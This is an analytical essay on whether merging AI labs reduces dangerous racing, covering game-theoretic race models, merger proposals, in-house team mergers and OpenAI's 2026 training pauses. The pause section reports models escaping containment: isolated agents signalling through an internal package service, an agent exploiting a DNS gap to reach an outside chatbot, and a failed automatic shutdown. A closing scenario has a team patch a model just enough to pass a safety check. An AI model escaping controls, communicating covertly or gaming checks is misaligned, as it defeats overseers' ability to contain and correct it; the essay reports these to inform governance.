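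Planned or not, the competition has raised some concern about safety. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reviewed translations of China's safety standards for generative AI as of December 2025. The standards require developers to label and sample training data and outputs, mainly to catch content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET was unsure how far companies would follow them amid the "rush" to develop new models. Chinese developers are rushing to catch up with American ones as well as to beat each other. Nobody has published a case in which a Chinese company skipped a safety test and gave a domestic rival as the reason.

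## The case for merging AI labs and the model of racing behind it, 2013–2026

Much of the debate over merging AI labs draws on a mathematical model that predates OpenAI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to get ahead by giving up some safety. They concluded that more teams usually mean more danger, and that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

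### A race between two teams

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

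In an example with µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams know nothing about their own capability or each other's, and both choose a safety of 0.8. If one drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. Each team therefore has a reason to keep cutting safety until both reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

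With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety of µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. Three teams would face a 67 percent chance of disaster, and five teams 80 percent. If the enmity between two teams were halved, winning would be worth so much less to them that neither would cut safety at all.

Knowing more makes the teams less safe. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it must cut its safety far enough that the weaker team gives up on overtaking it. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. At an enmity of 1, a team chooses a safety of half its capability.

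For two teams with µ equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

### What a merger changes

In this model, a complete merger removes all the danger because a team with no rival chooses complete safety. That result follows from the model's assumption that only rivalry makes teams hurry, but the Soviet bomb project hurried without a domestic rival.

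A merged project might also keep several teams that each want to be first. In the formula, *n* is the number of competing teams, regardless of who owns them. If five companies became one project with two competing teams, the risk for teams that know nothing would fall from 80 to 50 percent. If all five carried on as rival divisions, the merger would not reduce the risk that comes from the number of teams.

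Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, and people plausibly mind losing less when the winner is a colleague. They may still mind a lot, as Korolev and Glushko did while working for the same state. Colleagues also see more of each other's results, which moves the teams toward the right of the table.

Suppose two labs start with full enmity (1.0), no knowledge of capabilities, and a 50 percent risk. A merger that makes their capabilities public and lowers enmity to 0.75 raises the risk to 56 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to 42 percent. The merger reduces the risk only if enmity falls below about 0.63, a drop of more than a third.

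This calculation is probably too pessimistic about today's labs. In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" described AI research as being in a state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Frontier labs can now test each other's released models, so they start closer to the right-hand column. From there, any drop in enmity lowers the risk.

### When knowing more helps

The harm from information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) adds luck to the model, so a small lead only improves the odds of winning. Rivals still cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close together, but they compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Public information is then safer than private information, except in races where a small lead nearly decides the result. A project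 director could make an internal race less decisive by not giving all the chips for the next training run to the team that is slightly ahead.

Several models from 2026 examine other things that merged teams might learn about each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop development for good. The danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, development always ends at some finite point. If they learn slowly enough, both can keep racing until disaster. A common owner could presumably pass on this information faster than two secretive companies would.

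Fudenberg and Koh also find that a monopolist would keep going as long as the next step raises its future profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. For example, it would work another month if that raised future profits by 3 percent and added a 2 percent risk of disaster. A merged project without internal rivals would face a similar choice. It might stop sooner if the government counted the harm to everyone else, or later if the government badly wanted a military lead.

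*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed of these models and separates the reasons for racing. In it, labs compete for a commercial prize while risking a shared catastrophe. With three equal labs, each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083. Labs acting together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

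The table shows how long the labs take to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe on the way:

| Case | Months | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs, arriving early matters half as much | 29.4 | 49% |
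| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| One pace set for all three | 69 | 6% |

Removing one of three labs helps about as much as keeping all three and halving the reward for finishing early. Removing that reward entirely helps far more than either. A merger that ends the competition for customers but promotes whichever team finishes first would replace the old reward with a new one.

In Gan's model, the race also ends if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research adds to a hazard that it shares in full. Teams inside a merged project could share their findings with each other without also giving them to foreign rivals, as open publication does. But they would have to share the findings themselves, promptly and completely. A weekly progress report that shows only who is ahead is closer to the public information in the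 2013 model.

The percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, setting one pace for everyone reduces it to about 4 percent, which is still a large improvement but much smaller in percentage points. Each lab in the model keeps its own compute, so Gan's results don't include the extra speed a merged project could get by pooling chips.

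Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, divide a fixed pool of resources among firms and find that splitting it more ways shifts more of it from safety to speed. With many firms, each may race even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt it anyway. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes the race more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few firms, it can make the race safer. These results favor a merger that leaves very few firms, each with plenty of chips.

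Merged teams may also become more alike. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar. Teams that share code and data could have this problem even within one company.

Besides the mathematical models, there is a little evidence from human subjects. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind in a two-player game. This fits the 2013 result for teams that know only their own capability. If the link holds for real projects, the main concern after a merger is the team that expects to lose its place.

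### What the merger proposals assume

"Situational Awareness", an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, did the most to popularize the idea of a merged project. He thought competition might push every lab to rush through the most dangerous period, when AI begins to improve itself, and that Western labs would have to coordinate if they wanted to use part of their lead to work on safety. He expected them to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028.

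Aschenbrenner suggested two arrangements. The labs, cloud companies and government could form a joint venture, or the labs could work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A joint venture could put everyone under one manager, but defense contractors compete for orders, so the second arrangement might preserve the race, with the Pentagon as the customer. Aschenbrenner wanted a clear chain of command, but he asked how the project would be organized and did not answer.

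In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Groves ran that project through one chain of command but paid for several ways of making bomb material, so the comparison leaves open how an AGI program would be organized internally.

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, mostly about security, for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They declined to choose among nationalization, contracts and looser incentives. If one department had to oversee the project, they favored the Energy Department, but most of the specialists doubted that the government could run the project day to day. They therefore recommended a public-private partnership in which the labs would do the technical work and the government would oversee security, control of the AI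 and the chain of command.

Harris and Harris's plan would leave the labs' managers with a great deal of power. It could also leave the labs as rivals, because they write much more about keeping Chinese spies out than about which lab would train the next model. They heard repeatedly that some labs filter what they tell the government, and they wanted officials to talk directly to researchers. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders neglected security because improving it would make them lose their place in the race. The researcher admitted having no direct knowledge of this, but if the guess is right, leaders would still have that reason to neglect security under a partnership that lets the labs keep competing.

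The comparison with the atomic bomb is weak in several ways. Aschenbrenner notes that American companies may make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his project would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. The Manhattan Project was secret even from most of Congress, but Harris and Harris found general agreement that an AI project's electricity use would give it away. They also point out that private investors have already paid for the labs and expect a return. Cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget.

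The most important difference for racing is probably that Groves's uranium plants depended on each other, whereas two AI teams that can each train a complete frontier model want the same chips and offer the same product. Merging them would create something closer to the rivalry between the Thor and Jupiter missile programs, unless the director gave them different jobs.

### Forethought's case against one project

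Forethought has made the most careful comparison of a single Western project with several. It thinks a merger may reduce racing less than it seems to, partly because teams inside the project may still race and because regulation could slow separate companies. It therefore compares a merger with well-regulated competition as well as with an uncontrolled race.

They also argue that competition can improve safety, though they do not know whether the benefits outweigh the pressure to cut corners. A lab has a reason to look for faults in a rival's system and to publish safety research that makes it look more responsible. It may also build a safer product if customers want one and can tell the difference. Customers would find that difficult, because even the principal of a weapons program often can't measure how much care a lab takes. It is more plausible that labs would look for faults in each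 other's work, since Livermore's scientists did so with Los Alamos.

Forethought calls it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Its best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that a single project would probably be net bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose abuses, less need to sell its best models to the public, and closer ties to the president. Forethought also doubts that merging would much reduce the danger of AI escaping human control, since China would probably speed up in response.

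They disagree with Aschenbrenner that a government project is inevitable. For example, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. They also suggest a compromise in which a central project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. The companies would still compete over products, but one project would manage the largest training runs.

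Forethought says it would have to reconsider if regulation proved unable to reduce harmful racing between companies. The record since then is not encouraging. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies submit to voluntary safety audits, but the accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

Another argument for merging is that each separate project adds a chance of disaster. If three projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 27 percent. In one version of Gan's model, each lab adds its own fixed source of hazard. Labs may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* likewise finds races more dangerous when the eventual loser has more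 influence on safety. The 2013 model leaves out this effect because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster.

This is a strong argument for having fewer dangerous training runs. It supports a merger only if the merged project cancels some of them. If three companies become three teams that each train a frontier model, all three chances of disaster remain. The chances are also correlated, since a method that all three teams believe is safe could fail for all of them at once.

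### Shares and mergers in 2026

The public debate in 2026 was mostly about who should own AI labs, not whether to merge them. In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed public wealth fund, Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic was staying out. In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

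Supporters of public stakes in AI labs want the public to share in the labs' success. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of such deals overlook their civic benefits. Even if that is right, a 5 percent stake would do little about racing. Suppose three labs compete for a prize of $300 billion. A fund with 5 percent of each lab collects $15 billion whoever wins, so it gains nothing when one lab beats another. But the other shareholders, who own 95 percent of each lab, collect $285 billion if their lab wins and nothing if it loses. The fund would have good reason to want a slower race, but with only 5 percent of each lab it would have little power to slow it.

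A merger would put one manager in charge of the budget, the chips and the decision to start the next training run. The government could do this by contract or by law without owning the companies, and owning them all would not necessarily put them under one manager.

Opponents object to public control in either form. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether AI is as dangerous as its developers say. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, recalls that when Ford, General Motors and Chrysler dominated the American car market, they innovated along similar lines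 and their models looked alike. If nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, merging labs could do harm by reducing the variety of approaches. But a single project can fund different approaches without making its teams race, and rival companies sometimes copy each other.

On the other side, Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026) that a weapon of mass destruction should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Nationalization would settle who owns the labs and whom their managers answer to, but would not by itself settle how many labs there are. The Soviet state owned all of its missile bureaus, and China's state aircraft company owns both the Chengdu and Shenyang manufacturers. The plan by Schneier and Sanders might also leave two public agencies.

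The government could also leave the existing labs alone and start one of its own. UChicago Harris (2026), describing the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports that a public project designed to put safety ahead of speed could make private competitors more cautious. That depends on the public lab staying cautious when it falls behind. If Congress judged the lab's managers by how well they kept up with OpenAI, the government would be funding another competitor in the race.

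## Whether one authority can restrain its own AI teams: evidence from 2023 to 2026

The director of a merged AI project would have to restrain teams that used to compete for chips, staff and customers. Google and Meta have each put rival AI groups under one manager. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped its teams from training their best models.

### Google and Meta merge their own teams

Google had two leading AI laboratories until 2023. It started Google Brain in California in 2011 and bought London-based DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

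By 2022 DeepMind and Google Brain were both training large language models. That March DeepMind published Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times its size, using about the same compute, because it was trained on more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. A week later Brain published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but was trained on only 780 billion tokens, about 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, Brain could have made better use of the same compute by training a model of about 145 billion parameters on nearly four times as much text.

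Brain may well have started training before DeepMind had its result, and it is unclear when the two teams shared their findings. But Google paid for two large efforts on the same problem, and the more expensive one did not benefit from the other's results.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. He said this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, ran the merged laboratory. Jeff Dean of Brain became Google's chief scientist. He and DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals led the technical work on a shared model, Gemini, which was first released that December.

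The merger took longer to complete than the announcement suggested. Google moved more model builders into the new laboratory in April 2024 and the team behind the Gemini app that October. The two former laboratories no longer built competing flagship models, but the hurry continued. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the Gemini staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity. The next month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling the release experimental, and published a safety report on the model about three weeks later.

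Meta's researchers fought more openly over chips. The Information reported in 2023 that the team behind Llama, Meta's language model, had competed for computing power with another team building a rival model, and that many of the researchers behind Llama left afterward. Meta dropped the rival model and moved Llama to a new group called GenAI, while FAIR, the older research laboratory, concentrated on longer-term work.

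After Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg moved Meta's AI work into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put Alexandr Wang in charge, the founder of a data company in which Meta had just bought a 49 percent stake for about $14 billion. By August the organization consisted of a small new team for the main models, the research lab FAIR, a product group and an infrastructure group. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organization but spared the new model team.

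This settled who would build Meta's main model, but Meta's leaders still disagreed about its purpose. In December The New York Times reported that two senior executives wanted Wang's team to use Facebook and Instagram data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first.

In both companies, the owner could end a contest between model builders by choosing one model and moving people to it, and both owners did so to go faster. There is no public evidence that rivalry inside either company led a team to skip a safety test, and pressure from OpenAI is enough to explain most of the haste.

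### OpenAI stops its own training

OpenAI's first pause in 2026 followed a July incident during an internal test of hacking ability. Its models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other left messages in an internal service for storing software components and used the same service to reach the internet.

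On August 7 OpenAI also concluded that a model it was preparing for release, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes what the company stopped:

- Right after the break-in, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let them resume case by case.
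- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. This is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on September 1, and customers were using the model by September 11. The pause therefore did not keep Astra off the market for long.

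The second pause began on September 20. An agent working on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause a run if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, the staff missed that deadline by about two hours.

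OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It scrapped the model involved and planned to train a new one from scratch. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, a reprint of an Associated Press story, quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a new three-stage system: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Training now runs without an internet connection, and OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

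OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new halt system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the shared machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built an off switch into a program. If the halt system itself fails, the models' output also stops. The delay occurs because computers briefly store their permission to run a model before checking it again, and 日本時事新聞 reports that engineers are trying to eliminate it.

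### What a short pause can tell us

The pauses are good evidence that a company's managers can halt several teams at once, even when the work is expensive and urgent. Nothing public suggests that any team refused or secretly carried on. Groves and Ustinov had similar power over their scientists, but neither used it to stop work so everyone could check for danger.

The September pause was a mild test, though. It lasted 11 days, and OpenAI itself chose what to stop and when to resume. After July, the company also had an embarrassing security failure to answer for. Because the pause applied to every team in the company, none fell behind the others. We would learn more from a pause that stopped one team for several months while another team's model went ahead.

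OpenAI's competitors also kept working. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, discussed a joint pause with rival laboratories, but the technology journalist Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI was also short of compute and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

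Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A merged project would have an advantage, because its director could order every team to stop on the same day without asking competitors to agree or breaking competition law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a middle course, in which the laboratories act together and governments change their incentives and help with monitoring.

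### Several chatbots for one Pentagon

The US government has so far bought or adapted AI models instead of training its own frontier models, but its agencies have still duplicated one another's work.

In June 2024 the Air Force's research laboratory opened NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the military's unclassified network. The Army's AI Integration Center built a similar one, CamoGPT, and the Army bought a third from a company called Ask Sage. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its network, citing data security. The block left soldiers with only the Army's own systems, though it may also have been a reasonable precaution.

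The services mostly duplicated each other's work. Their chatbots did nearly the same job, nobody had announced that the best one would replace the others, and there is no sign that the teams hurried to beat each other. Each service had its own network rules, its own budget and impatient users, which is enough to explain why each wanted its own chatbot.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a shared platform, GenAI.mil, for about three million military and civilian staff. It started with Google's Gemini, and the department later added models from xAI and OpenAI. The Air Force began to wind down its own chatbot, NIPRGPT. The services resisted far less than they had over missiles, probably because no service's budget or main mission depended on a chatbot.

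The Pentagon deliberately kept its suppliers competing. In the summer of 2025 it signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI for military use. It was buying from rivals more than funding rival development, since the companies were training their models anyway. Together the contracts were worth at most $800 million, less than 0.3 percent of what cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure that year, so the Pentagon could not have slowed the four companies much by threatening to withhold the money.

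The companies competed for the government's business. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for a dollar, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents. At those prices, they were evidently seeking future orders and influence.

Having several suppliers gave the Pentagon leverage in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement had similar limits. Glushko could refuse to build the N1's engines because the armed forces could not easily replace him, but the Pentagon had another company ready. Replacing Anthropic was still not simple, and Trump gave the Pentagon six months to do it.

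Competition can thus weaken a supplier that wants to hold back for safety or ethical reasons. If one merged project were the only source of advanced models, its staff would be harder to replace. Whether that would make AI safer depends on whether the staff or the government was being reckless.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission looks more like the start of a national project. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order told the department to build a single platform for scientific AI, using data and supercomputers from its 17 national laboratories. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of them.

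In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. None of them had to merge with another or stop training its own models. The companies remained rivals, and the department gained access to several of their products.

Los Alamos and Livermore, old rivals in weapons design, had already begun working with different AI companies. In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and that summer Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 employees. Livermore scientists were also due to get access to the Los Alamos machine, so the two arrangements overlapped. The overlap was fairly harmless, and using two companies' models also lets scientists check one against the other.

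The clearest pressure to hurry comes from the deadlines set in Washington. The laboratories may well compete for the mission's money and computers, as they always have, but the executive order did not promise the mission to whichever laboratory finished first or threaten the others with closure.

### How teams could get around the restraints

The most obvious way for a director to restrain a team is to control its compute. A team can't start a large training run without chips, and the director can see where most of the chips are. But teams can call a training run an evaluation, borrow compute time from a friendly group or find an outside partner with chips. Some Soviet designers diverted resources in much the same way. Limiting chips also limits ability only loosely. DeepMind's Chinchilla was much better than its earlier model Gopher with about the same training compute, because it was a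 smaller model trained on more data.

A developer can also fail to deliver the compute it promises for safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to getting it and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A merged project could break the same kind of promise unless its safety team controlled its own chips.

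Google tried a form of shared credit when it gave Gemini one leader from each of the old laboratories. If both teams get the same recognition and the same next assignment, neither gains much by keeping a discovery to itself. But people outside the project still reward individuals. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who might get such an offer wants others to know who made a breakthrough, and may hold an idea back until credit for it is secure. Shared credit also lets people leave the dull work to their colleagues.

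**Review before each stage** lets a director stop a model before it reaches more people. Teams can resist by setting the launch date first. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week and invited employees to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its staff.

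A team can also avoid a review by staying in the research stage, where OpenAI allows very large uses of a model, such as the 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A team that can win fame or promotion with such results may choose to stay there longer. The model behind most of the July break-in was never meant for release, so a review held only before release would have missed it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a stricter rule that would require a company to document its safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a complete safety case an aspiration, because nobody yet knows how to make one as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

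A **safety body outside the teams** is supposed to judge such evidence without caring who wins. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that AI companies' policies tend to share. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, which senior management can reject. A board committee oversees management's decisions. A team that dislikes a recommendation could therefore ask senior management to reject it. The team can also control what the group sees, since the people training a model know most about its faults.

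Formal authority over a laboratory can collapse if its staff can leave. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not ordered anyone to stop training a dangerous model, so this was not a direct test of a safety veto. But it had clear legal power to dismiss Altman and could not keep him out. If the government absorbed every American frontier laboratory, staff would have fewer places to go, but they could still resign, and a government that needed them quickly might give in.

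In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for settling disputes and for "cool off periods" to limit conflicts of interest. A team should find it harder to pressure these assessors than to pressure colleagues. But the assessors still depend on the company for access, and a secret government project might admit fewer of them.

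The last resort is **a halt order**. In the 1950s Washington could enforce its ban on an Army satellite by checking one stage of one rocket, but a laboratory may have thousands of model runs going at once. OpenAI's 35-second system solves much of that problem for runs connected to it. A team could still keep a run off the system, or dispute an alert as false until the run is nearly finished. Both would be harder if one central office controlled every chip and an alert automatically stopped work until someone explained it.

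Unlike rocket stages, AI models may also resist control. In July they defeated the controls meant to contain them, without any team telling them to. Monitoring them also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. A team under pressure will see that it could use that compute to compete with its rivals instead.

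### Two teams and a failed review

Suppose a merged project has 90,000 chips. Teams A and B get 40,000 each, and an independent safety team gets 10,000. After 12 weeks the director will give the next large training run to whichever team has the better model.

At the end of week eight, the safety team finds that Team A's model got around a restriction in four of 200 trials. A proper repair means stopping the main run for three weeks. Team A could instead spend an afternoon training the model to behave in those four situations, pass a second test and carry on. The flaw would remain in other situations, though, and a deeper audit might find it, in which case Team A would lose the contest.

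Much depends on what the director does with Team A's idle chips. Say that the teams have equal chances of winning if they use equal amounts of compute, and that Team A's chance falls to 35 or 20 percent as it drops further behind. These chances are invented, but the amounts of compute follow from the rules:

| Rule during the repair | A's compute (chip-weeks) | B's compute (chip-weeks) | A's chance after a real repair | A gains from a false repair if the audit's chance of catching it is below |
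|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gets A's chips | 360,000 | 600,000 | 20% | 60% |
| The safety team gets them | 360,000 | 480,000 | 35% | 30% |
| The safety team gets them, and A gets three extra weeks | 480,000 | 480,000 | 50% | 0% |

The last column comes from comparing Team A's two choices. A false repair keeps Team A's chance of winning at 50 percent unless the audit catches it. If the audit catches half of all false repairs, that chance falls to 25 percent. This is better than the 20 percent Team A gets from an honest repair under the first rule, but worse than the 35 percent it gets under the second.

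The first rule gives Team A the strongest reason to cheat, though it looks efficient because no chips stand idle. As in the 2013 race model, a team takes the risk because losing is so much worse than winning. The third rule removes this reason to cheat by comparing the models after equal amounts of compute instead of on a fixed date.

It also has drawbacks. The project finishes three weeks later, and if failing a review carries no penalty, a team may submit careless work and let the safety team find the faults. To discourage this, the director could allow extra time only for a first failure. The safety team also gains chips whenever it fails a model, so the spare chips would be better used for something unrelated, such as serving customers. The director should run the same 200 trials on Team B's model before letting it continue, because two teams that share code may share the flaw.

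All this assumes the director can wait. A director who has promised the president a model by week 12 will probably cut Team A's three extra weeks before anything else.
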